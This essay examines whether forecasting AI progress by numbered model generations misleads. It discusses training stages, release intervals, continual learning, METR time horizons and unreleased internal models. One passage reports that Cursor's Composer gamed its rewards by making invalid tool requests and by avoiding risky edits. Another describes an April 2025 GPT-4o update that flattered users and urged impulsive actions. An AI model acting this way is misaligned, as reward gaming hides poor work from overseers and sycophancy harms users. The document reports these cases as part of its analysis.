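# Does thinking in discrete model generations distort forecasts once AI trains AI?

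## What is a model generation, and why do forecasters count in them?

A model generation is a set of AI models that a developer presents as a single advance over its previous models, usually with a new version number. The best-known series is OpenAI's GPT, with GPT-2 released in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020, GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025. Many people use generations as a unit when thinking about the future of AI. Forecasters estimate when a "GPT-6-level" system will arrive, scenario writers describe each named model building the next, and lawmakers draft legal duties meant to cover the next generation. This habit formed when new large models were rare and people did all the work of building them. Developers now update their models much more often, and AI systems do part of the research that goes into new ones. Whether counting in generations still produces sound forecasts depends on what exactly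 a generation is, and explaining that requires some terms from model training.

### The life of one model

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is a useful example because outsiders have pieced together much of its history. Like other large language models, it began as a network with random weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. In pre-training, the large first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of data, and the training program adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that GPT-4.5's pre-training used between 40,000 and 100,000 specialised chips for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024.

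During a run, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, because runs routinely fail midway and have to restart from an earlier copy (Ball and Ramakrishnan, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025). The usual measure of a run's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses.

Post-training is any further training of a pre-trained model. Some of it uses examples and ratings from people to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Some of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. Ball and Ramakrishnan say pre-training took up roughly 99 percent of a model's training compute under the older practice. By mid-2025, industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20 percent.

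A developer's staff can start using a model well before the public does, which is called internal deployment. GPT-4.5 was released about five months after its big training run likely ended. Post-training, safety testing and any internal use take place in such a gap. Release can also come in stages. Anthropic let partner organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software bugs ahead of the public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A release may also be temporary. OpenAI priced GPT-4.5 at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o and, as Fortune (2025) reported, had not decided whether to keep offering it to outside developers in the long term.

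### Four things under one name

A name like "GPT-4" therefore refers at once to a set of weights, an amount of training compute, a release date and a level of capability. This is useful to a forecaster only if the four change together, so that knowing one allows a decent guess at the rest. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, compute and capability both rose with the version number. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's database.

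| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 106 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 163 |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 10 |

GPT-3 took about 160 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times the compute of GPT-3. Observers rounded this to a hundredfold increase for each whole version number and about tenfold for a half step. OpenAI's engineers thought in similar multiples. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, describing the work on GPT-4.5 as "aiming for another 10x jump".

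If each generation uses a fixed multiple of the previous one's training compute, forecasters can use version numbers to measure compute. Two more whole steps from GPT-4 give about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for a "GPT-6", and a forecaster can then ask in which year anyone could afford the chips. Capability also seemed to rise with the version number. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. In Epoch AI's comparison, that horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Few other measures cover so many years, because newer models get nearly full marks on most of the tests that GPT-3 could do at all.

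GPT releases were never as evenly spaced in time as they were in compute. Fifteen months separate GPT-2 from GPT-3, and nearly three years separate GPT-3 from GPT-4. OpenAI's training compute grew about fiftyfold a year in the first interval and between four- and fivefold a year in the second. Across notable AI models, Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, a pace at which a hundredfold increase takes about three years. So a GPT generation was a ratio of compute, and by 2023 forecasters already had weak grounds for treating it as a length of time.

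One model name could also cover several sets of weights. OpenAI issued an incremental update of GPT-4 in June 2023 and a more substantial one in April 2024. When Epoch AI compared GPT-4 with GPT-5, it had no scores for the original March 2023 model on three of its tests and used scores from the later versions instead.

### How the bundle came apart

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its o-series models, which it trained with reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built these models on GPT-4o and its smaller version, and that the additional training used between 1 and 30 percent as much compute as training the base models. The range is wide because OpenAI disclosed so little, but even a 30 percent increase is far less than a tenfold one.

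The gains were large but uneven. According to Epoch AI's *o1-preview*, a page of test scores, the new model got 82 percent on a set of hard competition mathematics problems, where GPT-4o got 51 percent, and 31 percent on a mock version of a still harder contest, where GPT-4o got 6 percent. On a set of graduate-level science questions the two were level, at 50 and 49 percent. In its announcement, *A new series of reasoning models for solving hard problems*, OpenAI described "a new level of AI capability" and said it was therefore "resetting the counter back to 1". Because OpenAI did not call the model GPT-5, anyone tracking progress by GPT number would have missed these gains.

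The o-series also made capability depend less on a model's weights alone. These models do better on many tasks with more computing power and time to think, so the same weights can perform at several levels, depending on how much the user or developer is willing to spend.

GPT-4.5 was the opposite case, since it used much more compute but improved only modestly. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, put its pre-training compute at ten times that of GPT-4. That figure is uncertain, because another dataset from Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only three times GPT-4. Karpathy recalled how hard it had been to find clear examples of GPT-4 beating GPT-3.5, and he expected the same difficulty when he began testing GPT-4.5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that GPT-4.5 would be the last model the company built by the old method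 of ever larger pre-training runs.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025, very likely with less training compute than GPT-4.5. On the old pattern, it would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported an estimate by Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, that a run of that size would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses rough, illustrative figures to explain why OpenAI had a cheaper option. Suppose a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With new reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could achieve the same performance after only $20 million of pre-training. Applying those techniques to a model as big as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

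The drop in compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 refers only to the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The drop may also have been temporary, and Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5.

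Meanwhile, METR's time horizon, a measure of capability, grew 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch AI judges both that gain and the 36-fold gain before it consistent with the long-run trend. Yet many users were underwhelmed. The forum post *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, whose writer had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, instead describes a product release, "a family of models plus a router" that picks a model for each request. Users were probably underwhelmed because they had already received part of the gain in models with other names, such as o1.

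### The loop, and how long it takes to go round

Theory also encourages people to think in generations. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the underlying picture, in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at creating AI.

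AI research automation is the use of AI systems to design, train and test AI systems. This creates a feedback loop. A model helps researchers find a better way of making models, the developer uses it to make a new model, and the new model is more capable of helping in the next round. The loop exists even while people do nearly all the work. Early examples include AI systems that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and others that help write the code for new AI systems.

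There are several such loops, and they differ enormously in length. An AI that redesigns its own scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools and instructions, can finish a round in seconds. Better pre-training takes months to show results. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord calls the time for one full turn of a loop its generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations and epidemics. He warns that some loops will not produce distinct generations of AI. The forum discussion *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* draws a similar distinction between GPT-5 training GPT-6 from scratch, which produces a series of models that can be numbered, and GPT-5 turning itself into something else, which does not.

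Generation time differs from the release interval, which is the time between two public releases. A developer might release an improved model every two months, each made by further post-training the same pre-trained base, while also using its current models to help design and pre-train a new base over eight months. The release interval is then two months, but the generation time of the pre-training loop is eight months, because the AI's ideas about pre-training take that long to produce a better AI researcher. If the developer's staff start using the new base the day it is ready and the public gets it half a year later, the generation time is still eight months.

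New model releases are much more frequent than big training runs. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place on Epoch AI's composite index of model capability changed hands 17 times between early 2024 and mid-2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. That figure covers all developers together, so it overstates the pace of any one of them. Still, seven weeks is about half the shortest estimate for GPT-4.5's pre-training run alone.

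Generation times can shrink. OpenAI needed 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 a single Microsoft data center in Atlanta had the capacity for 23 runs of that size every month. That figure measures total capacity, so a single run would not necessarily finish in a day or two. Developers also tend to use new capacity for more experiments and bigger runs, which lengthens generation times again.

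### Two ways to go wrong

Most feedback comes in steps when examined closely. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound grows in jumps about a tenth of a second apart, because each louder burst has to cross the room before the microphone picks it up. Listeners often hear a continuous rise, and a continuous equation is good enough for most purposes. Whether the steps matter depends on their length relative to the period under study.

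One possible error is to treat a smooth process as a series of steps. The reception of GPT-5 seems to be an example. According to *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, many policy people in Washington took the launch as a sign that AI capabilities would not improve much further. If so, they were judging more than two years of fairly steady progress by how one product felt in launch week.

The opposite error is to treat a process with real delays as smooth. Equations in which AI capability continuously feeds its own growth assume that every improvement contributes to further progress immediately. But a better pre-training recipe has no effect until someone completes a training run with it, and Ord shows that if each feedback loop takes some minimum time, the most explosive growth these equations allow is impossible. Some loops take only seconds, such as rewriting the scaffold around an unchanged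 model, but they affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and Ord expects their gains to run out quickly.

Either error counts as a distortion only if it changes something that people rely on. It might produce a wrong date. In mid-2024, a forecaster who tied the next large gain in mathematics to the next hundredfold increase in compute would have been waiting for a pre-training run of about 10²⁷ FLOP, which You did not expect before 2027, but o1-preview delivered a large gain in September 2024. The error might also produce a wrong estimate of the speed of progress, as in the talk of a stall after GPT-5, or false confidence. The hundredfold rule was based on three ratios, ranging from about 70 to about 160, and the next whole-numbered model did not fit it.

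The remaining kind of distortion is a rule that triggers at the wrong moment. California's bill SB 1047 of 2024 would have placed safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of its supporters defended that threshold as a rough proxy for the generation after GPT-4. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, the month o1-preview was released. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that people disagree about whether o1 would have crossed the threshold, and that o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many leading ones at coding and mathematics, almost certainly would not have. A forecaster who writes "GPT-6-level" as shorthand distorts nothing if they would reach the same date, speed and margin of error without it.

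## How do developers train and update models between version numbers?

Changing a model can take a developer anywhere from a single evening to several months. The largest change is a new pre-training run, which starts from random weights. The smallest, which leaves the weights unchanged, is an edit to the instructions the developer places before every conversation. Public names correspond only loosely to these changes. Developers rarely publish how long the changes take, so some of the durations below are estimates.

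| Kind of change | Typical duration | What the developer reuses | Public name |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pre-training run | Three to five months for a very large model | Data, code and methods, but no weights | Usually new, if the model comes out at all |
| Continued pre-training | Probably weeks | All the weights, as a starting point | Often new |
| More reinforcement learning on the same base | Weeks to months | The pre-trained base | Often new |
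| Behavioural update | Hours to a couple of months | The base and most of the post-training recipe | Usually the same |
| New tools, memory or instructions | Hours to weeks | All the weights, unchanged | The same |

### New runs and old bases

A pre-training run occupies so many chips for so long that a company has to schedule it, and can postpone it. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to allow time for security and alignment work. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve future ones. Both measures lengthen the generation time of the pre-training loop, regardless of when models are released.

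A new training run does not always produce a new public version. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a chart of the company's models that included three it had not released, from August, September and November. A count of public Claude versions would have missed all three. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A new version name also does not imply a bigger training run. The same article quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train. That is under half of Epoch AI's main estimate for GPT-4.5.

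Continued pre-training keeps a model's existing weights and trains them further to predict text, usually on a mixture of new and old data. Developers also call it mid-training when it prepares a model for a particular kind of work. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the coding company Cursor built its model Composer by mid-training an open-source model and then applying reinforcement learning. Cursor thus reused the most expensive stage of another developer's work and gave a new name to a model whose base was not new.

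More reinforcement learning on an existing base is harder for outsiders to recognise, but some recently published figures for pre-training loss help. This loss measures how badly a freshly pre-trained model predicts text, so a lower number is better. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. If two models from one company have the same loss but very different abilities, the difference probably comes from later training.

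oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists several such cases from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss, yet they score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, with scores of 127 and 142.5. At 0.902, o3 reaches 149. GPT-4.5 has a much better loss, 0.876, and scores only 137. Equal losses do not prove that two models share a base, but these fit Epoch AI's presumption that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. The losses are comparable only within a company, because each developer measures them with its own code. OpenAI, for instance, uses text from its own codebase that it keeps out of training, as Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

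Release dates are a poor guide to how long this later training takes. Last Week in AI's *5 new models, 9 misalignment incidents, some Dots* (2026) lists the launches of GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. OpenAI was almost certainly preparing both at once, since a week is hardly enough time to train, test and deploy a model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Over the following year, it issued five major updates to the version in ChatGPT, about one every ten weeks, without changing the model's name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes these updates. Engineers train a base model on good example answers, then apply reinforcement learning, using a set of reward signals to score the model's responses. These signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer,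 among other things. Changing a signal or its relative weight changes how the model behaves.

OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them. The April 2025 update included a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changes involving memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

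None of the formal checks caught this. The model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before deployment and decided to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within six days, GPT-4o had moved from the old weights to the new ones, had its instructions changed, and returned to the old weights, all under the same name.

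ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The update's faults were in how the model treated people, so a forecaster of AI capability could reasonably ignore it, but for someone studying how AI affects its users, this unnumbered update mattered more than many numbered ones.

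### A new checkpoint every five hours

Cursor updates Composer much faster, using its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, describes the process. Daily Dose of Data Science dates their account to March 2026.

Each of Cursor's training cycles begins with billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. Cursor turns the users' behaviour into rewards, based for example on whether an edit stays in the code or the user sends a dissatisfied reply. Training uses these rewards to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then runs its test suites on the new version and deploys it if they show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship several checkpoints in a day.

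In comparative tests with real users, this training made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the code. Dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent and response delays by 10.3 percent. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't report how many users or training cycles were involved. The results show that the method can improve a working product, but they provide no basis for estimating how much it could achieve if Cursor ran it for a year.

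A common weakness of the method is that the model can also find ways to collect rewards without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as the program that reads files, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such requests as bad results. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. The rate of edits would have fallen sharply if staff had not noticed and changed the reward.

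The length of the loop depends partly on how quickly users respond. Most currently react to an edit within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks in the background, with people returning only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be clearer but arrive later, so more capable agents could slow this loop.

Even at its present speed, the process consists of steps, because each checkpoint stays fixed while it serves users, until the next one replaces it. Steps of five hours are effectively continuous for a forecast in years. But Cursor does not rely on these updates for its largest gains. According to Pulse 2.0's *Cursor*, the company and SpaceXAI are also training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute, and expect a substantial improvement from it.

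### Changes that leave the weights alone

A model's performance also depends on its scaffold, the software around it, which developers often call a harness. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it also updated the harness of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model and harness together completed tasks on Mind2Web, a test of using websites, 1.9 times as fast as the previous combination. That figure doesn't separate the effect of the new weights from that of the new harness, which a developer could have released without the model.

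Memory features work in a similar way. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Claude appears to remember earlier chats because it can look up information about them in a separate database. Other systems search the web or a collection of documents and add what they find to the context, the text a model can take into account at one time. Some models can hold one or two million tokens of context. They can learn a new task from that text without any change to their weights, an ability OpenAI first demonstrated with GPT-3 in 2020.

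The essay *When Memories Get Good* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more doubtful after spending over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his own production work. Patel (2025) found that a model co-writing an essay began to make good suggestions after he had corrected several paragraphs, but lost that understanding when the session ended. Summaries of earlier work helped less than he hoped. His coding assistant often undid an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

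Models have become much better at long tasks since Patel wrote in June 2025, but his complaint persists. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* observes that a deployed system may accumulate logs and documents and still be no better on day 500 than on day one.

### OpenAI Five and Rerun

Before any of these products existed, OpenAI tried to keep a single model in training for most of a year while nearly everything around it changed. The model, OpenAI Five, played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network with about 159 million weights that learned by playing against itself and older copies of itself. The project ran from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, with many restarts and 180 days of actual training.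 It used 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, or about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

The researchers kept revising the network and its rewards, and they added features of the game one at a time. The game's publisher also issued new versions with different rules. Such changes can alter the number of inputs or the size of a layer, and then the old weights no longer fit. The team's answer was a set of techniques it called surgery, which builds a new network that at first plays exactly as the old one did. Let π be the old policy, the rule that turns an observation *o* into probabilities for each possible action, and let π̂ be the new one. Surgery then requires that

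π̂(*o*) = π(*o*) for every observation *o*.

If the network needs an extra input, engineers can set the new input's connections to zero, so that it has no influence until training gives it some. Where the game had changed too much for an exact match, they settled for an approximate one. They carried out more than twenty surgeries, about one every two weeks, and many other attempts failed.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public, although 3,140 of those wins were games that opponents abandoned. The researchers then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch, using only the final versions of the game, the network and the settings. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original compute, and won over 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five, and it was still improving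 when the researchers stopped training it.

This result could support either approach. Nobody could have trained Rerun at the start, because its settings came from ten months of work on OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after each of twenty surgeries would have lengthened the project from 10 months to 40. They call this comparison naive because in practice they would have made fewer changes. It also assumes that Rerun took two months, as they write in one place, but elsewhere they date it from 18 May to 12 June 2019, which is less than four weeks. At that pace, twenty restarts would have taken about 16 months.

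However, the model that went through surgery levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached. The experiment does not show why. The old network may have become harder to train, or Rerun may have benefited from having the best settings throughout.

The project also produced evidence on why fast updates help. In the final system, the machines playing the game fetched new weights about once a minute. When the team deliberately trained on games from about eight versions earlier, which were only a few minutes old, learning slowed significantly. Cursor has the same reason to replace its checkpoints quickly, since it wants to train each model on data which that model produced. The project named only two agents, although the first went through more than twenty redesigns under the same name.

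### Why developers still start again

The best-known obstacle to updating one model indefinitely is catastrophic forgetting. A network spreads its knowledge across shared weights, so training on new material can overwrite what it learned before. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that it may be worse in larger language models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) adds that safety training is just as exposed, because further training could erode a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which is stored in the same weights.

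Developers can reduce how much a model forgets during new training by mixing old data with the new. They can also freeze the base model and train a small set of additional weights on top of it, a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA takes little compute and preserves the original knowledge, but it suits small adjustments better than large new skills.

Long training can also damage a network's ability to learn. Some networks that have trained on a long series of changing tasks learn the next task more slowly than a fresh network would, which researchers call loss of plasticity. OpenAI Five's lower ceiling is consistent with this but does not prove it. Even a network that still learns well may have the wrong design. Surgery can add inputs or enlarge a layer, but a new architecture may be unable to use the old weights. A developer that has found better data and settings can also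 use them from the start of a new run, and Rerun suggests that this can save a lot of compute.

Testing also relies on fixed versions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the usual sequence as training a model, freezing its weights, evaluating it and deploying it. An outside institute's report on a model is useful because the public will receive the same weights that the institute tested. If the weights kept changing afterwards, the report would gradually go out of date, and someone would have to decide when to test again. Developers also need fixed versions so that they can reverse updates. OpenAI could withdraw its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within a day or so because it still had the previous version.

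### How far deployed models learn continually

In research, continual learning means that a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. It can work well on narrow problems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested it on maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations introduced over five years. A prediction model had to learn each new configuration while staying accurate on the older ones, which remained in use. Storing all the sensor data and retraining repeatedly is often impractical in such factories. The study combined continual learning with a method for making decisions under uncertainty and compared it with alternatives, including ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. Continual learning predicted better, and its cost-related measures were more than 40 percent lower than those of the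 alternatives.

The configurations at Bosch are variations on one kind of task, whereas a general-purpose language model has to retain law, chemistry and several programming languages while it learns something unrelated. Experiments that test this are still small. In November 2025 Google researchers presented Nested Learning, a design in which some weights update quickly to absorb new information and others change slowly to protect the old. Their test model, HOPE, beat standard language models on several benchmarks, but it had only 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, while outside estimates for Google's Gemini 3 Pro are around a trillion. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". The tests did not examine whether HOPE could acquire new skills in real use.

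In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that continual learning was still some way off for frontier models. Developers' disclosures since then fit that view. Kaplan's account of December 2026 still describes pre-training and reinforcement learning as successive stages, and Anthropic can still delay its next pre-training run or wait 14 days before using a new model to help with research. No leading developer appears to have released a general-purpose model whose weights change as it talks to users. Cursor's cycle comes closest. Its specialised model learns from users in batches, and each new version is tested before it replaces the last.

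Predictions have run well ahead of this. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as expecting continual learning to be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. With less than a month of the year left, no public system clearly fits that description, although a laboratory could have an unannounced one. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. One *AI 2027* writer, replying to Patel, gave even odds for the end of 2028. In that scenario, developers add a fine-tuning run every week and later every day, and the writer expects automated research to speed up the search for a better method.

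The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, also replying to Patel, expects AI systems to fully automate AI research before they match the best humans at learning on the job. People get more out of each experience and are better at judging whether they did something well, but Greenblatt thinks AI systems can make up for this with far more data and practice. Patel expected companies to release a broken early version of continual learning long before a complete one, because they have an incentive to ship any advance quickly. Cursor's five-hour cycle is arguably such an early version, limited to one product and one kind of work.

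## What do trend lines built on release dates miss?

To estimate how fast AI is improving, forecasters usually start by plotting released models by release date and score on some test. A curve through the points gives the score's doubling time, and extending the curve gives a forecast. These charts are better than counting generations because they use real dates. But they include only released models, and developers choose which models to release and when.

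### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known example is METR's chart of time horizons, the task lengths, measured in human working time, at which models succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. Skilled professionals spent 2,529 hours attempting most of them, and the geometric mean of their successful times became each task's length, *t*. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. For each model, the researchers fitted the curve

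P(success) = σ(β (log *h* − log *t*)).

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. The model's chance of success is therefore 50 percent when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is its time horizon. β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of *h* against release date. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days (95 percent confidence interval: 166 to 240 days).

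Even the release dates involve some judgement. Kwa and colleagues use the day a developer first announced a model. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 at the time of the tests, so the researchers tested later models that OpenAI described as equivalent and plotted them at the original models' dates.

The slope of the trend line is more reliable than any single data point. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's time horizon comes out too long, but the slope hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error in those times could still change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

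However, the same multiple of the time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons could rise quickly between 2 and 30 minutes without models improving unusually fast.

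The rows below list some of the horizons that METR and its staff have reported. They are only roughly comparable because METR enlarged its set of tasks over time.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

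The last figure is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is so wide because the tests contain few long tasks and Opus 4.6 could already do most of them. If GPT-5's figure is exact, the horizon doubled about every five months between the two models at the low end of that interval, and about every five weeks at the high end. A forecaster comparing just those two models can't estimate the current pace with any precision.

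In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The same day, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, METR published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

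### Indices that combine many tests

A composite index avoids depending on one set of tasks. Epoch AI combines 37 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so models can be compared even if they haven't all been run on the same tests. New tests can replace old ones that become too easy. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Epoch AI sees this index rising faster from early 2024.

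Anthropic has its own version of Epoch AI's index, probably with more tests, many of them internal. Claude Mythos Preview looked like a leap on Anthropic's version, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes its title from the size of that leap. But outside estimates using Epoch AI's version put the model on trend. The leap might have been real but temporary, if Anthropic had simply trained an unusually large model. Or Anthropic might have improved its models most on the tests it uses internally.

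An index also has no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that a degree Celsius is always the same amount of heat, but nobody has a scale on which one more point always means the same amount of extra capability. For time horizons, "eight times better" means tasks eight times as long, but the phrase has no clear meaning for intelligence in general.

### The same generations at different speeds

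Suppose Developer A's capability, by some measure, doubles every four months, and it releases a model once a year. Developer B's capability doubles every month, and it releases a model every quarter. Both always release the best model they have.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 4 months | 1 month |
| Release interval | 12 months | 3 months |
| Gain per release | 8-fold | 8-fold |
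| Average lag of the public model | 1.5 doublings (6 months) | 1.5 doublings (1.5 months) |
| Growth in one year | 8-fold | 4,096-fold |

If *D* is the doubling time and *R* the release interval, each release is 2^(*R*/*D*) times better than the last. The gap between the public model and the developer's best grows from zero just after a release to *R*/*D* doublings just before the next, so it averages *R*/(2*D*). The improvement per release and the average gap depend only on *R*/*D*, which is 3 for both developers. Someone who counts generations and notes how much better each one is cannot tell the developers apart, although B doubles its capability four times as often.

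On a chart with dates, the dots are twelve months apart for developer A and three months apart for developer B, so a fitted line gives the right doubling time for both. This works only because both developers in this example release their best model immediately, whereas in practice there is usually a delay.

If both developers hold every model back for two months, the average gap becomes (*R*/2 + 2)/*D*, which is 2 doublings for A and 3.5 for B. A's best internal model is typically 4 times as capable as its public one, and B's is 11 times as capable. The delay moves the whole line two months to the right without changing its slope, so a forecaster looking only at the dots cannot detect it.

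A changing delay is worse because it also alters the slope. If A's delay grows steadily from two months to six over a year, the public sees only eight months of progress that year. Capability still doubles every four months inside the company, but the line through its releases shows a doubling time of six months. A shrinking delay would make progress look faster than it is.

### Results from models nobody could use

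The gap became visible in October 2026 because unreleased models produced results anyone could read. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, covering 372 groups of related results. Many came with proofs that a computer can check. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, leaving 719.

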